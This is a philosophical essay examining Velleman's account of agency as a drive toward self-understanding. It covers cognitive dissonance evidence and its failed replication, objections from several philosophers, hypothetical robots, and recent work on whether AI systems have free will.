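Treating the aim as a drive helps answer one objection. Elijah Millgram, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, reports that readers often doubt that people want to understand their own actions as part of wanting to understand the universe. Many of these readers are academics who regularly teach students with no apparent wish to understand anything. But a student could have the drive without general curiosity. He might be bored by physics and still be alarmed to find himself in the garden at midnight with no idea why.

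Millgram also suggests that the drive is best seen as something Velleman's theory requires. Velleman needs a part of the person that the person cannot disown, and needs practical reasoning to be a kind of theoretical reasoning. A drive towards self-understanding would meet both needs. This doesn't show that people lack the drive, but it makes independent evidence for it more important.

### Cognitive dissonance

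Velleman looked for this evidence in psychology because philosophers found the motive he proposed implausible. In an essay from 2000, reprinted in *Self to Self*, he admits that the evidence is mostly indirect. The experiments put people in odd situations, and he compares the results to the noises a machine makes under stress.

Velleman begins with the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book *Self-Consistency* appeared in 1945. Lecky thought people try to keep their conception of themselves coherent, partly by behaving as it leads them to expect. He described an intelligent student who still can't spell after years of tutoring because he has come to think of himself as a poor speller. Lecky says the student "misspells words for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief". Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, since spelling mistakes and honesty have many causes, but he would like to believe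 that this motive for coherence is one of them.

Festinger and Carlsmith published the best-known experiment in 1959. People did a very boring task, and the experimenter then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later came to believe the task had been enjoyable, while those paid $20 still thought it was boring. Festinger and Carlsmith inferred that saying one thing while believing another had caused an uncomfortable "dissonance", which those paid $1 reduced by changing their opinion.

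Velleman explains the result by people's wish to understand themselves. The experimenter's authority was probably what made them lie, though they didn't realise it. The people paid $20 thought the money explained what they had said. The people paid $1 had no such explanation, so they found one by deciding that they had meant it.

The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival account, in which people infer their attitudes from their behaviour as an observer would, without any special motive. Velleman replies that an observer works out what someone's behaviour means only if he wants to know, and that Bem has therefore assumed the motive he meant to do without. This seems right when the inference takes effort, but people draw many conclusions without wanting to, and Bem could say that conclusions about their own attitudes are among them.

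Velleman's claim that researchers had reproduced the dissonance effect "hundreds if not thousands of times" now looks overconfident. Instead of varying the payment, researchers later varied how free people felt to refuse, a method they call induced compliance. One such experiment, which Croyle and Cooper published in 1983, had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of this experiment, with improvements, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, which recruited 4,898 people.

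Most of the laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees, which students generally oppose. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told another group to begin. The reminder worked, since those students rated their freedom to refuse at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for the others. If the theory is right, the students who felt free should have moved further towards supporting the increase, because they couldn't explain their essays by saying that someone had made them write. But their average support afterwards was 2.60 out of 9, slightly lower than the other group's 2.66, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations.

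Vaidis and colleagues did find a difference between students who argued against their own opinions and students who wrote about a neutral topic. Both groups that argued for higher fees may have felt some dissonance, since both wrote what they didn't believe. But people may also persuade themselves just by thinking of arguments. Velleman needs a difference between people with a ready explanation of their behaviour and people without one, and the replication didn't find it. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) also criticise the wider research on dissonance for small samples and a lack of openness about methods and data. The replication didn't test the version with payments, so it doesn't refute the 1959 experiment, but it leaves that experiment with much less support than Velleman claimed.

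Even a reliable effect might have another cause. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, point out that later versions of the theory can be read as describing a need to protect self-esteem. Someone who has lied for a dollar may change his mind about the task because he doesn't want to look foolish. Velleman accepts that people have this motive and argues only that they also want to understand their own actions.

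The dissonance experiments also differ from the case of the walker, because people in them explain their behaviour after it has happened, whereas the mechanism holds behaviour back before it happens. Velleman argues that one desire lies behind both, because a person who wants to understand what he does can either work out his reasons afterwards or avoid acting until he knows them. But someone could have this desire and satisfy it only by working out his reasons afterwards, so the experiments could support the existence of the desire without supporting the existence of the mechanism.

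### Attribution and action identification

Velleman's other evidence comes from research on attribution, or how people explain behaviour and feelings, including their own. In 1962 Schachter and Singer told volunteers that they were testing a vitamin, but gave two thirds of them adrenaline and the rest a harmless salt solution. They warned some of those who received adrenaline that their hands might shake and their hearts race. Each volunteer then spent time with an actor who became either angry or giddy. The people who had received adrenaline without a warning copied the actor's mood more than the others did. Schachter and Singer concluded that these volunteers had taken their arousal for anger or high spirits and behaved accordingly.

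Velleman notes that critics have repeatedly questioned the methods of this experiment, so he adds others. In one, from 1974, Zillmann and his colleagues had someone annoy the participants, who then exercised vigorously. Participants who could retaliate some time after exercising did so more fiercely than those who could retaliate at once. Zillmann thought that the first group no longer noticed the effects of the exercise and mistook their remaining arousal for anger. A 1975 study of sexual arousal supported this, as people reported a stronger effect from erotic material when their bodies were still excited by exercise but they no longer felt that excitement.

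These experiments fit Velleman's view better than the dissonance experiments do, because self-esteem can't easily explain why anyone would want to act angry. If Zillmann is right, what people think they feel affects what they do next. But this supports only the claim that a person's conception of himself helps to move him, as nobody in these experiments held back because he lacked an explanation.

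Velleman (2004), in *Précis of the Possibility of Practical Reason*, also cites Vallacher and Wegner's work on "action identification". They argue that people can describe the same behaviour at several levels, such as pressing a button, ringing a bell or visiting an aunt. People tend to prefer the broader descriptions and switch to narrower ones when things go badly. This fits the idea that people usually act under some description of what they are doing, but it doesn't obviously predict that the walker will stop. If he loses the description "going to the chemist", he might fall back on "walking along the High Street" and keep walking. A broader description may also mention only an effect of the behaviour, and Velleman doesn't count knowing the effects as understanding.

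### Millgram's objection

Millgram's main complaint about the evidence is that people don't notice when they are reducing dissonance and are disturbed when told. The process seems to work only if they don't understand it. Velleman presents it as an example of practical reason, but it looks irrational to the people doing it.

Velleman's own explanation of the $1 result makes this worse. The participants can't decide afterwards that the task was enjoyable, since an opinion they formed after lying wouldn't explain the lie. They have to believe, falsely, that they thought so all along, so their wish to understand themselves leads them to a mistake about what they thought.

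Velleman could answer that a drive can aim at understanding and sometimes miss, just as people form false beliefs through processes that aim at truth. He could also say that people are disturbed to hear about the process because they lose the explanation they had relied on. These answers preserve the claim that the drive exists, but they don't show that it is practical reason. If people reject its effects once they see how it works, we need another reason to think it makes them rational in ordinary cases.

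### Habit, skill and impulse

A man who empties a bowl of peanuts while reading a newspaper doesn't know what he is doing, and nothing stops him. Velleman can call this mere activity and say that the mechanism governs only full action. But if anything the mechanism fails to stop is mere activity by definition, no behaviour could ever count against the claim that agents do nothing until they know what they are going to do.

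Hazlett has a harder example, because he knows exactly what he is doing. He is hungry, unwraps a bagel with cream cheese and bacon, and takes a bite. Eating it makes perfect sense, but he denies that he eats it partly in order to do something that makes sense. He says that adding this motive posits "one thought too many". Velleman does mean to include such cases, since he says that people's stories about themselves shape even actions as small as answering the phone or scratching an itch.

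Velleman can reply that the motive is in the background and would become noticeable if the behaviour stopped making sense. If Hazlett noticed that he was full and was unwrapping a second bagel, he might well pause. Yet he might pause only because he no longer wanted to eat, so this case is as ambiguous as the walker's. Hazlett concedes that his objection may miss the point if making sense is just a standard for judging actions, whatever the agent cares about. But a standard alone can't make the walker stop, so to explain the halt, Velleman needs a motive or a mechanism that affects what people do.

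Skilled activity raises a different problem. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to find an explanation for each movement. She doesn't need to if she already knows that she is trying to win the point, since this explains most of what she does. But suppose that mid-rally she plays a drop shot she hadn't planned, and afterwards can say only that it felt right. It may be her best shot of the afternoon, and it would be odd to class it with the peanuts just because she didn't know beforehand that she would play it. Velleman could say that "winning the point" covers the drop shot too, but it would cover almost any shot, so it doesn't explain why this one passed the test and the others didn't.

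Schapiro's example of weakness of will shows how impulses can get past the mechanism. She sits down determined to grade a stack of papers, and an hour later finds that she has only browsed the web, answered emails and shopped. She might say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" In one sense she knew all along, because each click made sense when she made it. Perhaps the mechanism let through a series of small acts because she understood each one, even though she didn't understand what she was doing over the whole hour.

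As Schapiro reports, Velleman thinks a weak-willed person may have misunderstood herself and tried to act on a disposition she doesn't have. The grader may have expected to grade because she believed she was more diligent than she is. Schapiro finds this unsatisfying, because someone can correctly predict her own weakness and still give in to it. Schapiro suggests that the grader lacks transparency, with one part of her not knowing what another is doing. She doubts that Velleman can accept this, since nothing in his account of psychology commits him to a mind with separate motivational parts.

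Velleman has another explanation of weakness of will. He thinks considerations can influence a person as reasons without her recognising them as reasons, so the reasons she would list may leave out the ones that move her. The grader may believe she has most reason to grade, while the relief of a distraction makes shopping more intelligible to her than grading. This is plausible, but it means that the understanding that allows her to act may be one she wouldn't give if asked.

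Some people act even while their own behaviour puzzles them. Suppose a man goes downstairs every night to check that the oven is off, though he remembers checking it twice already. On the way he asks himself what he is doing, can't answer, and keeps going. If he thought of himself as anxious, he could explain his behaviour and the mechanism would allow it, but suppose he doesn't think of himself that way. The case is easy to describe on Velleman's earlier view, because the desire to understand what one is doing can lose to a stronger motive. It is harder to explain if his behaviour has to pass a test built into the way he works. A built-in mechanism can fail now and then, but this one would have to fail every night in the same situation.

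## Whether a system with that mechanism is an agent

A man goes downstairs every night to check the oven. His desire to prevent a fire and his belief that checking will prevent one cause him to do it. On the account that philosophers usually credit to Davidson, that is enough to make the trip an action. But the trip doesn't feel to him like his own doing, and he may say afterwards that he couldn't help it. If a system with the inhibiting mechanism is an agent, its behaviour has to be its own, and the man's trip may not be his own in that sense. So Velleman needs an account of what makes behaviour a person's own.

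### Looking for a motive that nobody can disown

Velleman took up this question in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). He described the problem, as quoted in *Agency and Alienation*, as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". In one of his cases, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but loses his temper, makes sharp remarks and ends the friendship. Later he realises that he had wanted for weeks to end it. This wish explains his remarks, but he may feel that his resentment was talking and not him. Velleman concluded that a person's desires and beliefs can produce behaviour without the person producing it.

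The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already tried to say what is missing. He thought that a motive is fully a person's own if the person wants to be moved by it. This is a higher-order desire, meaning a desire about one's desires. A heroin addict who injects the drug while wishing that his craving would not move him lacks this desire, so the craving moves him against his will.

Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, and that people can disown those too. Suppose an addict wishes to be free of his craving only because his father despised addicts, and he resents having picked up his father's attitude. Even if he had a third desire to have the second, he might disown that as well. This leads to a regress in which each desire needs another to make it his. Watson tried to stop the regress by appealing to values, or what the person judges worth wanting.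 Velleman replied that people can also be alienated from their values. A woman whose parents thought rest was idleness may still judge every free afternoon a waste, and regard the judgement as theirs rather than hers.

Velleman thought that proposals of this kind were bound to fail, because a person can reject anything she can examine, and she is the one who does the examining. He therefore looked for the motive behind the examining, and in 1992 he identified it as the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He takes reasons to be considerations that make behaviour intelligible, so this desire amounts to a drive to make sense of what one does. When the woman asks whether to go on living by her parents' standards, she is trying to make sense of herself. She can ask the same about this drive, but she has to use the drive to ask, so she can't step back from it as she can from her upbringing.

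This drive also intervenes when a person's motives conflict, as we expect an agent to do. It adds its force to the motive that would produce the more intelligible behaviour, as it did for the woman choosing the salad. Velleman concludes that when the drive regulates what happens, the person is doing it.

But it isn't clear that a single desire can both be impossible to disown and settle which motive a person acts on. Nobody can lose the desire to act for *some* reason and still be an agent, so this desire is a good candidate for one that nobody can disown. Yet it doesn't settle the motive, because a person usually has some reason for each of the things she might do. A desire to act for the *best* reasons would settle it, but people can stop caring about that and still act.

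### What Velleman took back

Velleman had earlier suggested that the aim of self-understanding might belong to a system inside the person, which weakened this argument. A person could step back from such a system and disapprove of it, and the regress would start again. Velleman therefore withdrew the suggestion in 2004 and identified the drive toward self-understanding, in functional terms, with the agent.

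He compares the drive to the point between your eyes from which you see everything. You can see that point at a distance in a mirror, but you are still looking from it. He identifies the drive with the agent in the sense that behaviour guided by it is attributable to the person. He allows that the person could dislike or disapprove of the drive and still be unable to withdraw from it.

This change makes it harder for a machine to qualify. Engineers can easily give a component the job of checking a machine's behaviour, but on the revised view the machine would also have to use that component when it thinks about itself, if it ever does.

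### Three devices

Suppose a factory press has a lockout that lets it move only when an operator types a command on a list in its memory. The lockout holds back behaviour, but it has little else in common with Velleman's mechanism. Recognising a command is at most like having a label for one's behaviour, and the man who forgot why he was walking along the High Street had a label but still stopped. The press also has no motives for the lockout to hold back and no description of itself, so if anyone acts when the press comes down, it is the operator.

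A warehouse robot with a self-model comes closer. One of its programs sends it to the charging point when its battery runs low, and another sends it to the loading bay when a parcel arrives. The self-model records which programs are running, where they usually send the robot and what has happened recently. Before each movement, the robot checks whether the self-model can explain the movement. If a faulty wire starts to turn its wheels towards the stairs, nothing in the self-model explains going there, so the robot stops. The robot's programs are something like motives, and it checks whether they and its circumstances explain each movement, which is what Velleman requires of understanding.

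But this robot makes no decisions in Velleman's sense. When the battery is low and a parcel has arrived, the model can explain a trip to either place, so the test allows both and the stronger program determines where the robot goes. The model may predict the outcome, but the prediction doesn't help cause it. If the model predicted a trip to the loading bay while the charging program was stronger, the prediction would be wrong, so the robot has no epistemic freedom.

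Suppose the robot's expectations also affect where it goes. The charging program pushes with a strength of 5 and the parcel program with a strength of 4, and when the robot announces where it expects to go, this adds 2 to the push in that direction. If it expects to go to the loading bay, the pushes are 6 for the loading bay and 5 for the charging point, so it goes to the loading bay. If it expects to go to the charging point, they are 7 for the charging point and 4 for the loading bay, so it goes to the charging point. Either expectation would come true, so the robot is epistemically free. If the battery is nearly flat and the charging program pushes with a strength of 9, the robot goes to the charging point even if it expects to go to the loading bay. Velleman's starving woman, who can't decide whether to eat, is in the same position.

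It also matters where the expectation comes from. If a random number generator supplied it, the expectation would be self-fulfilling, but the robot wouldn't be responding to a reason. Velleman would want the robot to expect whichever trip makes more sense given its self-model, which might record, for example, that the robot told a driver ten minutes ago that his parcel was on its way. A robot that forms its expectations this way does almost everything that Velleman says an agent does.

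The argument from disowning is harder to apply to the robot. The robot never assesses any of its programs, so it can't disown its charging program any more than it can disown the mechanism that checks its behaviour. Velleman picked out the drive to understand by contrasting it with motives that a person can step back from, and the robot has no such motives. He could require that an agent be capable of reflection, or he could say that the robot is an agent simply because of what its expectations do.

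### Dennett's robot

The second answer is close to the one Velleman gives about a robot that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined. Dennett's robot produces a running story about a character called Gilbert. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, someone who looks like you soon hits Gilbert in the story. Dennett stipulates that the robot is a dumb machine and doesn't know it is creating a character. He thinks the human brain also composes a story, and that the self is the story's fictional hero. He compares the self to an object's centre of gravity, which is useful in physics but isn't a physical part of the object.

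Dennett also denies that purposeful behaviour needs a central controller. A termite colony builds mounds and sends out raiding parties, although no termite has a plan for the colony.

In "The Self as Narrator", Velleman agrees that people make up their selves but denies that this makes the story false. In his view, "we really are the characters whom we invent". In his example, someone locks the robot in a closet. It calls for help, and later writes a thank-you note to the person who let it out. Velleman points out that a robot clever enough to write the note could also announce beforehand that it was going into the closet and ask people not to lock the door. It would then need to go there, or people might look for it in the wrong place. So the robot can make its story match its life either by reporting what it has done or by doing what it said it would do.

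Once the robot does both, its story helps to control its behaviour. It can then truthfully say that it is going into the closet partly because it has just said that it would. Velleman thinks people often do the same. Someone pottering about the office at the end of the day may say "I'm going home" to get herself out of the door. The story is therefore a central controller, although there is no supervisor hidden in the brain.

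Velleman finds support for this in Dennett's discussion of Sybil, a psychiatric patient with several apparent personalities. Dennett suggests that Sybil and her therapist composed these like chapters of a novel, and that she then went out and engaged the world with them. But if her brain were only a collection of parts acting independently, Velleman asks, why didn't her feet act out one personality while her mouth told the story of another? He infers that whatever controlled her speech responded to her movements, and whatever controlled her movements responded to her speech. The inference depends on case histories that Dennett treats with caution.

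Velleman also cites research on voting. When asked, far more people say they will vote in the next election than actually do, but those who say yes are still more likely than average to vote. Velleman thinks many of them vote because they predicted they would. These two facts don't establish this, because people who already meant to vote would be more likely to say they will.

Suppose the robot is stuck in the closet and a program called "fear" begins searching for ways out. The robot reports that it is getting frightened. Breaking down the door would continue this story better than backing up its hard disk, so both the fear program and the robot's tendency to keep its story coherent now incline it to break down the door. The robot acts frightened partly because it has described itself as frightened. Velleman argues that a creature that keeps its story coherent in this way, and acts it out,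 would be an autonomous agent. He leaves open whether it would be conscious.

Gilbert also does better than the warehouse robot when it comes to disowning. He could write a chapter complaining that he is a slave to his own story, but the part of the robot that tells the story would have to write it. He would then be like the woman who must use her drive to understand in order to question it. But the robot might write the chapter only because such complaints are common in novels about robots, in which case it wouldn't have reviewed any of its motives.

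Functional tests for real AI systems can be less demanding than Velleman's. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) proposes three conditions, partly inspired by Dennett. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and those states must be what makes the difference to its actions. List thinks we should settle whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it this way. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will, but Martela (2025) argues that some agents built on language models have "functional free will". List's conditions don't mention self-understanding, so a system could meet them without having the drive that Velleman identifies with the agent.

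Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to measure whether language models represent the outcomes of options they don't choose. He trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from a model's internal activity, on tasks in which each option led to a fixed outcome. In the main test, with 293 pairs of tasks, the probe's paired accuracy was 2 per cent, while a comparison method using only the text and the model's choice reached 19.5 per cent. In a later test with tighter controls, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Sion concludes that these results don't settle whether the models represent such outcomes. Velleman's account also requires an agent's expectation to guide its choice, and Sion stresses that finding a representation wouldn't show that it did so.

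### Chewing gum and catching the bus

Alfred Mele objected that Velleman's account leaves out ordinary acts such as chewing gum. A woman chewing gum on a bus seems to be doing something, even though she isn't choosing between possible futures.

Velleman replies in part that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions determines what counts as an action. Behaviour counts if it is close enough to the clearest cases, and how close it has to be depends on what is at stake. Nobody on the bus may care whether the woman is really *doing* the chewing, but a judge who has just told her to stop would. On this view, there may be no single answer to whether the third warehouse robot is an agent. It might be close enough for someone who wants to predict where it will go, but not for someone who wants to blame it for a late parcel.

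*Agency and Alienation* supports the objection with a less trivial example. A woman puts on her coat, leaves the office, buys a newspaper and catches the bus home. She hardly deliberates and expresses no deep values, but nothing she does is defective. Ordinary facts about what she wants and believes explain her action, and the paper argues that no special state of mind is needed to make it hers. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. People can have more or less self-control, respond better or worse to argument, and put more or less of themselves into what they do, and no single state accounts for all of this.

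Velleman can say that the woman knows why she is doing each of these things, and that her drive to understand would show itself if she found herself on the wrong bus. His theory then covers her, but this relies on a background motive, as his reply about the bagel did. His only answer about the gum is that it isn't a clear case.

### Whether the drive is the person

Watson asked Frankfurt why a desire should count as a person's own just because it is about his other desires. We can similarly ask Velleman why a drive should be the person just because he can't step back from it. A person also needs his memory to reflect, since without it he would lose track of the question. He can't examine his memory without using it, yet nobody thinks his memory is the agent.

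Velleman can answer that the drive both makes reflection possible and adds force to one motive against another, while memory only makes reflection possible. This seems right about memory, but it requires him to give up the idea that being impossible to disown is enough.

The answer also leaves a puzzle about disapproval. The addict's disapproval of his craving suggested that the craving wasn't fully his. Yet Velleman allows that a person might disapprove of his drive to understand, and that the drive would be no less his. Suppose an addict's craving were so constant that he could never think without it. Velleman wouldn't want to say that the craving had become the agent. He can say that it only accompanies the addict's reflection, whereas the drive to understand carries the reflection out. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on his claim that reflection is always an attempt to understand.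 Someone who thinks people also reflect to find out what is good could reject that claim.

Korsgaard's view that an action comes from the person as a whole suggests a different objection. Katsafanas (2018) sets out her reasoning in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*. People who are aware of their motives can stand back from them, so they need a principle for choosing among them. Principles such as doing whatever one wants most, or doing the honourable thing, unify a person to different degrees. Korsgaard argues that only Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act on principles they could will as laws for everyone, unifies a person completely. If she is right that action requires this kind of unity, a drive that tips the balance between motives seems to be just one more part of a divided person, even though it settles what the person does.

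*Agency and Alienation* similarly objects that Velleman's special state is "literally too little", because whole human beings are agents. It adds that the state arrives too late, since the person is already involved in the causes of her action before the state does anything. An addict who regrets his craving still has to admit that it is his. The paper contrasts him with people who have anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in which a hand moves against the person's will and none of the person's desires explains what it does.

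Velleman can accept that the whole person acts. A woman digests her lunch because her stomach and intestines do, and we don't conclude that they digest it instead of her. In the same way, he can say, she acts because one part of her has the function of an agent. The comparison shows that what a part does can count as something the whole person does, but not that it can count as her *acting*, because digesting isn't an action.

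His better reply is that without the drive to understand, a person's thoughts wouldn't be coherent enough to form a point of view. If so, the drive unifies the person and isn't just one more part of them. This brings his view closer to Korsgaard's, though he thinks that understanding unifies a person and she thinks that a moral principle does. It also suggests why the third warehouse robot may not be an agent. Its expectations settle which of two competing programs wins, but nothing in its description shows that they give it a point of view.

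### How much understanding an agent needs

Katsafanas accepts that Velleman has good arguments that everyone who acts wants some knowledge of what she is doing. But Velleman also says that the better reason for an action is the one that would give her a better grasp of it. This requires her to want as much understanding as possible, and Katsafanas doesn't think the arguments show that she does. A person can want to know about quantum physics and be content with a popular book. She could likewise want to know about herself and be satisfied with very little.

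Velleman can't settle for the weaker claim, because he needs self-understanding to come in degrees. If every action achieved the constitutive aim, and achieving it made an action good, there would be no bad actions. Chess avoids this problem because a player only has to *try* to checkmate her opponent, and may fail. Velleman can say that every action aims at understanding and that bad ones achieve less of it. But if a person is content with little understanding, it is unclear why achieving only a little should be a failure by her own standards.

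Suppose the warehouse robot's self-model scores every possible movement from 0 to 10 for how well it can explain it. One version of the robot blocks any movement that scores below 3 and leaves the choice among the rest to its programs. Another always favours the movement with the highest score. If a trip to the charging point scores 4 and one to the loading bay scores 8, the first version allows both, and the second favours the loading bay. Neither version ever makes a movement that it can't explain. So even if people always know what they are doing, we can't infer from this which version they resemble.

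In 2004 Velleman said that someone who is unmoved by the fact that one action is more intelligible than another has stopped deciding what to do. That would rule out the first robot, but he states this stronger claim without proving it. A person choosing between two sensible ways of spending an afternoon may just do what she feels like, and it would be odd to say that she hasn't decided. Katsafanas's objection is a bigger problem for Velleman's account of better and worse reasons than for his account of agency, because a system that needs only a little understanding could still be an agent.

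### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. Katsafanas introduces the problem with two people who seem to be playing chess but move their rooks diagonally. If someone tells them they are breaking the rules of chess, they can say they are playing a slightly different game, "shmess". Enoch thinks a person who learns that all action has some constitutive aim can give the same reply. She can say she is content to be a "shmagent", who does roughly what agents do but without that aim.

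Velleman answered this sort of question in his 2004 reply to Hussain. Someone who asks whether to be an agent is asking what to do. On Velleman's view, he is therefore looking for a description under which he would know what he was doing, which means he is already in what Velleman calls the "agency game". He can leave it by taking drugs, jumping off a bridge or just dozing off, but if he decides to leave, that decision is his last move in the game. Velleman adds that reasons for acting apply to a person only while he is an agent, and that they aren't reasons to become or remain one.

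Katsafanas thinks Enoch's objection succeeds or fails depending on what "action" covers. If it covers everything people do intentionally, a shmagent would have to do things intentionally without acting, which is a contradiction. If it covers only a more refined kind of behaviour, people can avoid that kind and still do things intentionally.

This is a difficulty for Velleman because he answered Mele by limiting his theory to the clearest cases. If a woman can chew gum on purpose without the aim of understanding herself, then she is a shmagent while she chews. She could presumably spend more of her life that way. Velleman can reply that she would have to deliberate to choose such a life, and that deliberating would make her an agent again. But this shows only that she is an agent while she deliberates. If the bus ride needs no deliberation, she can be an agent when she plans her week and a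 shmagent for much of the rest of it. To answer Enoch completely, Velleman would have to claim that the drive is also at work when she chews gum, and Mele would ask for evidence.

Enoch later argued that even if people can't help doing something, it doesn't follow that they should do it. Katsafanas replies that the argument Enoch criticizes starts from what people can't help *aiming* at. An actor who means to stumble can do it well or badly because he has an aim, while someone who accidentally trips on the pavement can't. Katsafanas thinks that any aim provides reasons, and that an inescapable aim differs only in providing them for everyone.

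Some philosophers deny that merely having an aim gives someone reasons. A terrorist who aims to kill civilians would do better by his own standard if he put the bomb in a crowded place, but they think this gives him no reason to put it there, because he has no reason to be a terrorist. They could likewise ask what reason anyone has to pursue self-understanding. Katsafanas suggests that this question may make no sense when the aim belongs to action itself, since nobody can stand outside action to ask it.

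## Whether functional accounts leave out what makes action intentional

Velleman's reply to Enoch assumes that a system with the drive to understand itself really has aims and acts on them. Critics of functional accounts can object that the system's states aren't about anything, so it has no aims or beliefs. Or they can grant that its states are about its behaviour and cause that behaviour, but deny that the system does anything on purpose.

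### Two meanings of "intentional"

These complaints are easy to confuse because "intentional" has two senses. In the technical sense, a state is intentional if it is about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. Smithies and Weiss use the word this way in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* when they call a person's fear of a barking dog intentional. In the everyday sense, an act is intentional if someone does it on purpose.

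A man who dreads blushing during a speech may blush because he is thinking about blushing, but he doesn't blush on purpose. So even a complete explanation of how thoughts come to be about things wouldn't tell us what makes an act intentional.

Velleman's inhibiting mechanism presupposes intentionality. It holds back behaviour until the person understands what he would be doing, and to understand one's behaviour is already to be in a state that is about it. The warehouse robot's self-model also presupposes intentionality, because it is a model only if the records in it are about the robot's programs and movements. If they are just electrical patterns that switch the motors on and off, the robot does not understand its trip to the loading bay.

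Functionalists usually explain what a state is about by what normally causes it, what it does and what it is for. The robot's record is about its battery because a low charge normally produces the record, the record sends the robot to the charging point, and engineers installed it for that purpose. In animals, evolution can take the place of the engineers. Velleman similarly thinks that belief aims at the truth because the mechanisms that regulate it are designed to make it true, and he counts evolution as one possible source of this design. He also allows that evolution may have made people too quick to believe that a predator is present. These beliefs will then often be false, but they still respond to signs of whether a predator is there.

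Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, questions this appeal to design. He imagines two computers playing chess. Both have mechanisms for winning, but the second also has one that breaks the rules whenever the first is too busy to notice. We would naturally say that the second computer is cheating. But if we consider only causes, we could equally say that it is playing a slightly different game and following all its rules. To call it a cheat, we seem to need to mention which game its designers or owners wanted it to play. Velleman admits that his account of belief relies on purposes like these. Hussain replies that Velleman set out to fit agency into a world of causes, and that it is no longer clear what that world is supposed to contain.

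Evolution seems to answer this for hearts, since a biologist can say that a heart is failing to do its job without supposing anyone designed it. It is harder to see how evolution could make a state be about something as specific as going to the chemist for cough medicine. Smithies and Weiss also think that what an experience is about depends partly on how it feels, so a system that felt nothing would lack at least that kind of content. These disputes are about perception and belief as much as action, and the blushing man would still be a problem for functionalists even if they were right about all of them.

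### The climber who lets go

Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. As *On deviant causal chains* points out, the climber's desire and belief cause him to let go and also make letting go rational from his point of view. A simple causal theory, of the kind Davidson had developed earlier, therefore counts his letting go as an action. Yet he didn't choose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally. Bill Brewer uses the case to show that someone who acts *for* a reason must meet a further condition.

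In a deviant causal chain, a desire and a belief cause the act they give a reason for, but the act is not intentional. Davidson responded that the desire and belief must cause the act "in the right way", but he came to doubt that anyone could say what the right way was without circularity.

Davidson's climber would be a counterexample to Velleman only if he expected to let go, which he never does in the original case. Suppose, then, that he thinks, "I'm going to let go, because I expect to", and has this expectation because he wants it to come true. The thought horrifies him so much that his palms sweat and the rope slips through them. His expectation is self-fulfilling, comes from a desire for its fulfilment and represents itself as having both features, so it meets all three parts of Velleman's definition of an intention. Yet he hasn't dropped the man intentionally.

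Velleman could say that the climber did intend to let go but didn't carry out that intention when he slipped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention has a similar case, in which a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. But if Velleman gives this answer, he needs to explain what carrying out an intention involves.

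His explanation, in his 2004 replies, is that practical knowledge causes the act "by way of the agent's inclination to do what he thinks". This excludes the climber with sweaty palms, who would have dropped the man even without that inclination.

The problem returns if we change the case again. Suppose the climber notices that his inclination to do what he expects is drawing him towards letting go, and the inclination horrifies him so much that his palms sweat and the rope slips. His expectation has caused the slip by way of the inclination, but he still hasn't let go on purpose. So Velleman has to add that the inclination must itself work in the right way.

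He can't simply rule out intermediate steps, because every action involves nerves and muscles. A better suggestion is that the expectation must guide the movement. If the rope caught on his glove, a climber who was letting go on purpose would shake it free, whereas sweating wouldn't free it. Some philosophers hope to explain this kind of guidance by studying systems that correct their own movements without acting intentionally. If they can, a functional account can include guidance.

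Guidance alone doesn't make a movement intentional. The newspaper reader's hand still found the bowl of peanuts after someone moved it, but he had no expectation for his hand to follow. Velleman can therefore exclude this case by requiring that a person keep adjusting his movements until they fit what he expects to do. A critic could imagine a climber whose panic made his fingers work the rope free from whatever it caught on. But the more his panic adjusts his movements to his expectation, the less obvious it is that he's letting go unintentionally. This suggests that deviant causes are a reason to add detail to the account, though not everyone agrees.

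### Anscombe's practical knowledge

Anscombe thought the problem of deviant causes was hopeless. When she described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", she meant a formal cause in Aristotle's sense, which makes something the kind of thing it is, as the order of letters makes them one word rather than another. Her phrase sounds like Velleman's view that an expectation causes the act, but his view concerns an efficient cause, which produces something, as a push opens a door.

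Suppose a woman is filling a kettle. On Anscombe's view, she is making tea partly because she knows that she is filling the kettle to make tea. Her knowledge doesn't come first and then happen to match movements that would have been tea-making without it.

A functionalist can accept much of this, because a thing's cause can be part of what makes it the kind of thing it is. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, even though the wind could make a hollow of exactly the same shape. Similarly, the woman's movements may be tea-making only because her expectation of making tea guides them. Her knowledge would then be essential to the act and also help to produce it.

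Another of Anscombe's arguments is harder to accommodate. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Butter is on the list, but the man buys margarine by mistake. If the detective has written "butter", he should correct his notes. But the man can't correct his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, because the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe thought modern philosophers had missed this difference because they treated all knowledge like the detective's, as something that has to fit existing facts.

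For Velleman, the shopper's intention is a belief, so it is false if he buys margarine. If he only wanted to know what he was doing, he could regain that knowledge by thinking "I'm buying margarine", as the detective would. Velleman can answer that the shopper also wants to explain his behaviour, and that none of his motives explains buying margarine.

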